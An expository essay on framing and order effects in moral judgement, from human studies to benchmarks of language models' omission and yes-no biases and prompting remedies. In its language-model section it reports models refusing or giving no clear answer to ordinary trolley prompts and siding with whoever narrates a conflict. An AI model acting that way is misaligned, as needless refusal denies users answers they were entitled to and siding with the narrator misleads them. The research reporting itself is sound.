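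One part of the experiment used the disease problem and a similar story about a nuclear accident. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent when they were described in terms of people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. Neither the instruction to reflect nor familiarity with framing research, which 62 percent of the philosophers reported, reduced the effect. Philosophers who called themselves experts on framing were no less affected.

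Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used the result to test Mandel's "at least 200" reading of the disease problem. On that reading, the wording should have affected answers equally whether a problem came first or second. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those people usually gave under the opposite wording, as if people had anchored on their first answer.

The 47-point gap among philosophers would prove an average error rate of at least 23.5 percent if one programme were right and the other wrong. That assumption is doubtful for this problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count the choice as a moral judgement because other people's lives are at stake. Demaree-Cotton leaves such studies out of her survey because she considers choosing what to do a different task from judging whether an act is morally right.

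In a later experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that the man should make the noise. The claim ended by mentioning either that the five would be saved or that the fisherman would be killed. This change in wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. The framing of the disease problem, however, had a significant effect on both groups.

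The philosophers' advantage in the shark story may be due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann tested several effects without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the result would not be significant with that correction. Across all five stories, the effect was smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but that difference was not significant either. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody could have predicted without an experiment which framings philosophers would resist.

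### Can people trust their intuitions without checking them?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the kidney adviser and the meta-analysis, drew a broad conclusion from framing effects in 2008. His target was moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. He argued as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
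2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and people ought to know it.
4. So in those circumstances, people are not justified in relying on their moral intuitions without confirmation.

Demaree-Cotton accepts that moral intuitions are open to framing but disputes that this makes them unreliable, because an intuition can be open to framing without being likely to change. Few beliefs are perfectly reliable, and people are justified in believing most of what they see even though eyesight is sometimes wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore had to show that framing makes errors likely, and he had described a 45 percent chance of error as clearly too high.

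Demaree-Cotton uses the difference between groups to estimate the chance that rewording or reordering a case changes someone's judgement. In one experiment she cites, a man called Nick sells a car and lies about a defect. Participants judged the lie once with a stranger as the buyer and once with a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 percent thought that lying to the friend was worse. When the friend came first, 66 percent did. From this 22-point difference, she infers that a random participant had a 22 percent chance of answering differently in the other order and a 78 percent chance of answering the same. She repeated the calculation for 30 significant framing effects from several studies and found that, on average, 80 percent of judgements stayed the same, with a range of 60 to 96 percent.

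If the wording determined everyone's answer (f = 1 in the table above), intuitions could be correct only half of the time. Some people draw this conclusion whenever one wording leads to "right" and another to "wrong", but Demaree-Cotton notes that it follows only under that condition. She also suspects that strange dilemmas exaggerate the problem, since people hold firmer views about everyday wrongs, and in other fields firm views have proved harder to shift by framing.

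McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not give the chance that an individual will change their answer. In the car example, 22 percent is only the minimum share who would change, because some participants might have moved against the trend and cancelled out others who moved with it. The two percentages are compatible with anything from 22 to 46 percent of people changing their answers, so between 54 and 78 percent would have kept the same answer.

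The argument has a second gap, because a judgement that stays the same under rewording can still be wrong. If lying to a friend is worse, 12 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second were mistaken, an average of 23 percent. If it is not worse, an average of 77 percent were mistaken. Demaree-Cotton's phrase "80% reliable" fits the evidence only if the consistent answers are mostly correct, which no framing experiment can show.

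Her main criticism still holds. A 22-point gap shows an average error rate of at least 11 percent, far below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 percent. Even if 46 percent of people changed their judgement, that would show a minimum error rate of only 23 percent. The framing evidence therefore does not prove his general conclusion, but it does not show that intuitions are trustworthy either.

Matters could be worse for the intuitionist outside the laboratory, where several frames may act on the same judgement. If four independent frames each had a 20 percent chance of changing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. Demaree-Cotton mentions this worry but knew of no research on how frames combine. An average of 20 percent could also mean either that everyone is occasionally vulnerable or that a fifth of people always are, and she admits that a person might find the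 second possibility harder to accept. McDonald and colleagues add that the acceptable error rate depends on what is at stake. For example, a rate that is harmless in a thought experiment may be too high for a doctor's decisions.

Intuitionists can also retreat to a more modest claim. W. D. Ross thought that people know directly which features count for or against an act, but not what to do when those features conflict. In 2018 the philosopher James Andow tested intuitions about which features count, such as the belief that a bystander's death counts against pushing the bystander in front of a train. Framing had little or no effect on them, but in one experiment only 72 percent of participants agreed with a statement that was supposed to be self-evident. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some participants had taken the statement as a verdict on the whole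 act. When he made clear that it was not, agreement rose to about 90 percent. This is decent evidence that people share some stable moral starting points, but those starting points don't settle whether saving five lives outweighs the death of the person pushed.

### Or did people learn something?

Order effects could also arise because people learn something from the first case and apply it to the second. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a train may notice that pulling a switch also kills one person to save five. Their harsher verdict on the switch could then be an improvement. One of two conflicting answers would still count as wrong under the error bound, but it might be an earlier answer that the person has since corrected.

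Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings fit this interpretation fairly well. On a scale where 7 was extremely bad, people rated the switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They rated the push 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People seem to have applied a firm verdict on the push to the switch, where they felt less sure. But the ratings also fit the less flattering explanation that people simply wanted their second answer to match their first.

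A better test is to question people after they have seen all the cases. If they are learning from the cases, and the lessons do not depend on the order, people who saw them in different orders should end up with similar views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged the cases first and then a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order and 46 percent after the other, which suggests that they were not simply learning from the cases. In the 2015 study the difference disappeared, with figures of 59 and 62 percent. But that study differed from the first in several ways, and too few philosophers took part under the original conditions to settle the matter.

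Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested for learning more directly by questioning the same people three times over two weeks. A change of mind based on reasons should usually last, but people who had reversed a verdict by the second session were more likely than others to reverse one again by the third. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about 19 percent of the reversals. Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so the study cannot rule out learning from a new case, but it suggests that much of the change in moral judgements has little to do with reasons.

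### Would the opposite change be better?

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, another check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It is meant to detect status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs merely because it is the present one. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall considers whether lowering it would too. If they think both changes would be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. That may be true, but it would be a coincidence if nobody had set the level with its consequences in mind, so they should explain why the present level is better.

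Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people think a safe treatment to make everyone more intelligent would do more harm than good, but hardly anyone thinks making everyone less intelligent would be good. Opponents of the treatment might explain that evolution has already found a good balance, or that the change would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord accept that such explanations can succeed, but want opponents to give and defend them.

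Bostrom and Ord devised a second version for people who point to the disruption. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's intelligence, and doctors can offset the damage with a permanent treatment. Most people would want the treatment. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than people were before the contamination. Someone who thinks the doctors shouldn't prevent this accepts both the treatment and the higher intelligence, and must find some other reason to reject the same treatment today.

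The test can expose an unexplained preference for the status quo, which is a reason to suspect a mistake but doesn't prove one. It also covers only claims about overall consequences, so people who object to altering human minds on principle can oppose both changes without contradiction. And like other consistency checks, the test misses errors that are consistent with each other. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that more of a quantity is always better will pass.

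### How far do the judges disagree?

Daniel Kahneman, Cass Sunstein and the management scholar Olivier Sibony recommended in 2021 that organisations measure how much people differ when they judge the same case, which they call noise. The organisation gives several professionals identical files, has them answer independently, and compares the answers. Nobody needs to know the right answer to measure how much they differ. Executives at one insurance company expected two employees pricing the same policy to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

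Scatter sets a minimum for error in much the same way as a contradiction does. Suppose three judges sentence the same offender to 3, 5 and 7 years. The average is 5 years, and the sentences differ from it by 2, 0 and 2. Squaring these differences and averaging them gives (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. If 5 years is the right sentence, 2.7 is also the average squared error. If the right sentence is 2 years, the judges are off by 1, 3 and 5 years, and the average squared error is (1 + 9 + 25)/3, or about 11.7. The extra 9 comes from the constant part of the error, since the average sentence is 3 years too long and 3² = 9. In general:

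average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise² is 2.7 whatever the right sentence is. The average squared error is therefore at least 2.7, but nobody can say how much higher it is without knowing the right sentence. The equation also shows that reducing scatter lowers the error even before anyone has found the bias, as long as the average sentence stays the same. If the three judges discussed the case and all settled on 5 years, the average squared error would fall by 2.7 whether the right sentence was 5 years or 2. If they all settled on 7 years instead, and the right sentence was 2, the error would rise to 25.

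All of this assumes that there is one right sentence. Even people who doubt that can object to the scatter, because an offender's punishment should not depend on which judge hears the case. This is a moral premise, but few people would reject it. The kidney survey is a harder case, because its participants disagreed about whether a patient's children should count. Some of the scatter in their answers may come from carelessness, and some from honest disagreement about what matters. Asking each participant the same question again a week later would help to separate the two, since people with a settled view would probably give the same answer.

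## How do language models answer reworded dilemmas, and can prompts correct them?

Rewording is easier to study in language models than in people, because a researcher can put the same dilemma to a model thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with several hundred people. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was, which people hardly did.

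### Doing nothing and answering "no"

These two tendencies are easy to confuse, because "no" is usually the answer that leaves things as they are. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone with an important call and a roommate who has a serious problem. Here are three versions of it:

| Starting point | Question | What "no" means |
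|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Staying on the call |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Leaving to help |
| With the roommate, before the call | Do you go to the call? | Staying to help |

Anyone who answers "no" to both questions during the call contradicts themselves, because they would have to stay and leave at once. Cheung and colleagues call a general tendency to answer this way yes-no bias. Someone who would leave neither the call nor the roommate chooses inaction both times, which helps the roommate in only one case, but they do not contradict themselves in this way. Omission bias is a preference for not acting that persists even when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped.

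*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, Cheung and colleagues compared the answers of 285 people from a representative US sample with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The questions were 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so respect for rules does not explain the preference.

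The models also seemed more altruistic than people, but only when the altruistic option meant carrying on as before. According to 404 Media, they chose it 99.25 percent of the time in those cases, but about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Testing only dilemmas where altruism required no action would therefore have exaggerated how altruistic the models were.

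For the second study, Cheung and colleagues rewrote dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and recruited 474 new participants. Both biases appeared again in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study used everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Some questions asked about doing something and others about not doing it. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two forms, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, which included some older models, did not find the tendency to say "no" in GPT-4o.

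The last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model without fine-tuning, a version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Maier concluded that developers cannot detect such biases just by asking people to rate a model's answers. That seems right, since a rater who reads one answer at a time never sees that it contradicts another. But the study compared only one family of models. A model that answered at random would also have shown no bias, so the version without fine-tuning did not necessarily have better judgement.

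### Labels, questions and narrators

The label in front of an option can change a model's answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study that gave language models dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The model has to choose who dies, for example three elderly pedestrians or the family in the car. When Oh and Demberg renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", the small model Llama 2 7B almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. The new labels almost entirely reversed the moral preferences that the original study had inferred from the model's choices.

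A model that keeps choosing the same letter could appear to have moral preferences because the original set of dilemmas was flawed. Case 1 spared the larger group in about three-quarters of the dilemmas where the groups differed in size, and it spared the pets in about three-quarters of those that set people against pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour larger groups and to prefer pets to people.

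Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and tried 16 versions of the prompt, with changes as small as a punctuation mark. The most consistent of the four models they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of dilemmas. But some of its preferences were much firmer than others. In a further test, they compared its answers to three prompts at a time, using dilemmas that differed in one feature. The three answers did not all match in 16 percent of choices between people and pets, 22 percent of choices between more and fewer lives, and 70 percent of choices between men and women. Random guessing between two options would produce a mismatch 75 percent of the time. The model may have had no preference between men and women, which few people would consider a moral failing.

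Some rewordings change the question itself. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that a model designed to reason before answering gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o3. The original prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said "yes" 14 percent of the time. When Himmelreich asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the figure rose to 99 percent.

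Most of this rise came from cases where GPT-4o had earlier refused or given no clear answer, which it did 69 percent of the time. It had said "no" only 17 percent of the time. The two questions also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. In a better comparison, the prompt kept the word "should" but described the situation instead of naming it, and GPT-4o said "yes" every time. Himmelreich concludes that the original prompt had triggered refusals that hid the model's usual answer.

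When asked about pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said "yes" under any of the four wordings. GPT-4o mini said "yes" 92 percent of the time when Himmelreich asked whether it was permissible, and at most 7 percent of the time under the other wordings. The same model said "yes" to every wording of the trolley problem, including one that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its footbridge answers may not reflect a subtle distinction between what is allowed and what is advisable. Answers also changed over time. GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the original trolley prompt fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days, although the model version was the same.

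Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested a smaller change of wording, adding "not" to a proposal. They gave 16 models, including members of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series, 14 dilemmas with a proposal that the people involved "should" or "should not" do something. Four small models disagreed with "should" 76 percent of the time and with "should not" 77 percent of the time. Someone can consistently reject both by thinking the act is permissible but not required, so Elkins and Chun had people classify 198 of the answers. Only one explicitly called the act permissible. The commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement between models still dropped from 73 to 59 percent when the proposal contained "not".

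The way people tell a story when they ask for advice also affects the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had a language model edit 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, but the models changed their verdicts about as often when they saw the same post again, so those flips are little evidence that the edits mattered. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3 percent. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a narrator who is defending their own conduct deserves more suspicion than a neutral one. The effect of the instructions is harder to justify, since verdicts matched only 67.6 percent of the time between versions that changed where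 the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came before the verdict.

### Do newer models still say "no"?

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. Of the 20 dilemmas, 19 used the same stories as Cheung and colleagues. When a question ends "Answer yes or no", a model might choose "no" because of the word itself, because it comes last, or because it rejects the proposal. Huang separated these possible reasons by replacing "approve" with "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and using letters in place of "yes" and "no".

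The models' underlying judgements were fairly stable. Huang had them rate how acceptable each act was and converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. When the question was reworded, ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, while ratings of different dilemmas covered most of the scale. But some models showed a clear bias when they had to answer "yes" or "no".

Huang describes the chance that a model will favour an act with this formula:

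p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's rating of the act, m is the strength of the push from the question's form, and s measures how gradually the model moves from opposing to favouring an act as its rating rises. The sign is plus when the form pushes towards the act and minus when it pushes away. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1:

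| Rating of the act (θ) | Chance of favouring it, question pushes towards | Chance of favouring it, question pushes away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | over 99% |

The same push from rewording reverses a model's usual answer when the model is undecided, but has almost no effect when it strongly favours one answer. A model can therefore look resistant to rewording only because the test contains dilemmas on which it strongly favours one answer. GPT-5.4 mini, without extended reasoning, was steady even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in Huang's main analysis. Gemini 3 Flash also looked steady, but it was close to undecided on only three, and Huang's fit suggests that two strong pulls were cancelling each other out.

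Extended reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, reduced the largest biases but did not remove them all. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the bias towards an option's position, but the bias towards a word remained. GPT-5.6 Luna showed little bias in the ordinary yes-no comparison, but with letters as labels it showed a large bias tied to the verdict itself, which reasoning cut by about half. This bias mostly disappeared when Huang reworded whole questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, so its size depends heavily on the test.

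Huang avoided the yes-no format by asking models to say in their own words what they would do. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5 percent of their answers. Two other language models then classified the answers and never put the same committed answer on opposite sides. The bias towards "no" is therefore likely to matter most where software requires a one-word answer. Huang kept the text of each story fixed, so these results don't show whether free-text answers reduce the effect of how a story is told.

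### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 218 paired dilemmas to measure omission bias. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the version called the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the action frame and dies quickly in the omission frame.

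There are four possible pairs of answers:

| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first version, suffers in the second | Action bias |

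The omission bias rate is the number of "no, no" pairs divided by the number of pairs with two usable answers. Lee and colleagues calculate the action bias rate and the consistent rate in the same way, so the three rates add up to 100 percent. They tested eight models in their main experiment and five more, marked with an asterisk here, in an appendix:

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
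|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6* | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat* | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3* | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
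| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o* | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

In the three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model had the lower omission bias rate. Newer models did not always do better; GPT-4o had a lower rate than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never said "no" twice, but it said "yes" twice in more than a fifth of the dilemmas.

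OMIT always asks whether to intervene, so "no" always means doing nothing. A model biased towards answering "no" would therefore get a high omission bias rate, and the rates in the table may partly measure this yes-no bias. Cheung and colleagues designed their rewording to avoid this problem. Adding a question to OMIT such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would help to separate the two biases.

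### Can a prompt correct it?

Lee and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on their eight main models. They gave each model one version of a dilemma at a time, so it never saw the two questions side by side. The table shows the averages:

| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
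| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step thinking cut omission bias by 16 points but raised action bias by 8, so consistency improved by only half as much as omission bias fell. Stating a principle first had a similar effect: omission bias fell by about 9 points and action bias rose by about 5. The omission bias rate is not enough to judge a prompt, because it can fall while answers become less consistent. With step-by-step thinking, Llama 3.1 70B's omission bias fell from 11.0 to 8.7 percent, but its share of consistent answers also fell, from 84.4 to 74.8 percent.

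The averages also conceal large differences between models. The instruction to state a principle first lowered Gemma 3 12B's omission bias from 55 to 33 percent but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 49 to 90 percent. A developer who adopted the instruction because it worked on average could make a particular model much more biased.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps explains the results. The two harmful instructions ask for a tentative answer first. If that answer is not to act, the reasoning that follows may just defend it. Reasoning first lets the model form a view about the outcome that it can apply to either version. In one dilemma, a doctor's colleague illegally gives free medicine to poor patients. Asked to answer at once, Llama 3.1 70B would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report that was ready to send. After step-by-step reasoning, it gave most weight to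 the patients, declined to report the colleague in the first version and withdrew the report in the second.

The models' reasoning gives this explanation only mixed support. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had said "no" twice before receiving the step-by-step instruction. In 270 cases it became consistent, in 174 it still said "no" twice, and in 73 it switched to saying "yes" twice. Moral principles or similar language appeared in 61 percent of the cases that became consistent, but also in 62 percent of those that switched to "yes" twice. Mentioning a principle evidently does not ensure that the model applies it the same way both times.

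It is surprising that the reversed-default instruction failed, because imagining the dilemma with the other default seems the obvious way to correct a preference for defaults. But the instruction told the model to judge the imagined version separately, on its own merits, and did not ask it to reconcile the two answers. The result therefore does not show that a direct comparison would fail.

Further training may not solve the problem either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model rewarded in training for decisive moral argument came to sound surer but did not become more independent of the user. When the same conflict was told from each side, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before the training. Its acceptance of the user's framing rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent.

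### Why do people prefer to do nothing?

Psychologists studied omission bias in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine deciding whether to vaccinate a child against a deadly disease. Many were reluctant, even though the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease was. They became more reluctant when told that some children were at special risk from the vaccine and no test could identify them, even though the overall chance of death had not changed.

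A year later Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron kept a person's motive and the outcome the same and varied only whether the person acted. In one of their stories, a tennis player hopes that an opponent will eat something before their match that causes an allergic reaction. In one ending the player recommends the food, and in another the opponent orders it unprompted and the player says nothing. Participants often judged the recommendation worse than the silence, and those who did tended to think that the silence had not caused the illness. Spranca and colleagues saw this as the overuse of a good rule, since people who cause harm by acting usually intend it more clearly than people who fail to prevent it, but here the intention was the same.

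The vaccine study is stronger evidence of an error than the tennis story. A parent who wants only to keep the child alive should choose the smaller risk, just as a buyer who wants to survive a crash should choose the safer car. The tennis story is about blame, and someone can understand everything that happened and still think that the player who recommended the food did something worse.

### Is it worse to do harm than to allow it?

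Whether omission bias is an error depends on whether doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it, which philosophers have long disputed. In 1975 James Rachels argued that it is not. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other comes in planning to do the same, sees the child slip and fall face down in the water, and watches him drown. Rachels argued that if killing were in itself worse than letting die, the second man's behaviour should be better than the first's, and he thought it was not.

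Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing can agree that the two men acted equally badly and still reject the conclusion. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, pointed out in 1988 that a factor may make a difference in some cases and none in others. Both men wanted the child dead and could have saved him without sacrificing anything, and that may be enough to make their conduct equally bad. Doing and allowing may still differ morally when someone has a good reason for not helping.

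In 1984 Philippa Foot described two cases in which rescuers are driving to save five people from a rising tide. In the first, they pass one person who also needs saving, and most people think they may drive on. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the narrow road, and hardly anyone thinks they may do this, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Foot explained the difference by saying that the right not to be harmed is usually stronger than the right to be helped.

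Warren Quinn gave a deeper reason in 1989, arguing that if others could injure or kill a person whenever this did more good overall, that person's body and life would in effect belong to everyone. A strong right against harm, on his view, gives people a say over what happens to them. Critics reply that the five who drown lose their lives too, and that it matters little to them whether somebody acted. They add that the line between doing and allowing harm can be hard to draw, for example when a doctor switches off a ventilator.

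This dispute does not affect the yes-no bias. Whether someone is asked about leaving a call or about staying on it, the options and consequences are the same, so "no" cannot be the right answer to both questions under any view about harm. Researchers must choose the questions carefully, as the example of "should" and "should not" shows, but they do not need to know whether the roommate matters more than the call.

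OMIT's two versions involve different acts. A driver could refuse to order the deer's death because this would be killing it, and also refuse to stop the friend because this would prolong its pain. Both refusals would follow the same principle against causing harm, even though the deer's fate differs. Someone might also think that interfering with a friend's decision needs a better reason than not making a request. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and other superiors out of the second version because a model might say "no" out of obedience, but they still count a "no" out of respect for a friend's choice as omission bias.

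The defence is weaker in some of the other dilemmas. In one, a person owes money to a relative. The question in the first version is whether to start the repayment, and in the second it is whether to cancel a transfer the person has already scheduled. Doing nothing leaves the debt unpaid in the first version and pays it in the second. Neither choice involves the kind of injury that Foot and Quinn had in mind, so their arguments give little support to answering "no" both times. Someone who answers this way might still think both outcomes acceptable and see no reason to interfere.

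### How the benchmark settles the dispute

Lee and colleagues began with 680 dilemmas that had no obvious answer and turned 657 of them into pairs. To find the most contested, they had a language model answer each pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a follower of Kant, an Aristotelian concerned with good character, a care ethicist who starts from personal relationships, and a contractualist who asks which choice nobody could reasonably reject. They kept the 218 dilemmas for which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.

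A role that said "no" to both versions did not count as taking a side. Lee and colleagues reasoned that anyone who applies a moral view consistently should prefer the same outcome in both versions. That is true of a utilitarian but not necessarily of a Kantian, who may think that people have a stricter duty not to cause harm than to prevent it. If the Kantian role answered "no" twice for that reason, the filter would classify its principled answers as inconsistent.

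The instructions for the contractualist role have a similar bias. They tell the model not to rely on a person's permission to stay out of a situation, and to weigh the harms of inaction alongside those of action. Some contractualists would accept this, but it discourages one of the main philosophical reasons for answering "no" twice. A panel that included a defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and counted that role's "no, no" answers as a position, would have selected a different set of dilemmas.

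The selection of dilemmas also affects the reported rates. The eight main models said "no" twice in about 30 percent of the selected dilemmas and in about 12 percent of a sample of the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that their method finds dilemmas where omission bias is likely to appear. The same difference would also be expected if models hold back when a moral question is hard, as many careful people would.

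Lee and colleagues correctly note in their ethics statement that the omission bias rate "does not imply that either action or inaction is morally superior". But they still assume that a good adviser should favour the same outcome in both versions when they call a shift from "no, no" to a consistent pair an improvement. If that assumption holds and exactly one outcome in each dilemma is right, Gemma 3 12B's 56 percent of inconsistent pairs imply an average error rate of at least 28 percent. Without the assumption, the calculation does not apply, because both "no" answers could be correct. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that correcting a cognitive bias involves choosing how to fix it.

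This does not show that the models were following Foot or Quinn. Cheung and colleagues found that their models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, which suggests a general reluctance to act. A researcher could test this by dividing OMIT's dilemmas into those where intervening would harm someone and those where it would not. A model that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it should answer "no" twice mainly in the first group, while a model that is generally reluctant to act should do so in both.

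## When is neglecting probability a moral error?

Whether omission bias is an error depends on a long-running dispute about doing and allowing harm. Probability neglect, or giving too little weight to how likely a harm is, looks like a clearer mistake, because people who disagree about ethics can still agree on the odds. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that this neglect is worst when a possible outcome arouses strong emotions. He claimed that probability then affects people's choices much less than it should, not that they ignore it altogether.

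### The price of avoiding a shock

Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other participants imagined some chance of losing $20 instead. Sunstein reports the median answers:

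| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing money as to avoid a 1 percent chance, but only 1.4 times as much when the risk was a shock. There is nothing wrong with dreading a shock, but someone who weighs chances in proportion and would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay only about 10 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of one.

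People may treat real shocks differently from imaginary ones. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries that could end in an actual shock, and they distorted the probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies had with money. The format may also matter. A choice between lotteries lets people compare one chance with another, whereas Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants each saw a single figure, and a 1 percent chance is hard to judge on its own.

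Sunstein ran a similar experiment with 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer, and others a description of it as gruesome and intensely painful. When the risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. Emotion seems to have dulled the response to probability, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The highest answer on the form was "$800 or more", so the form could not have recorded a tenfold increase from $100.

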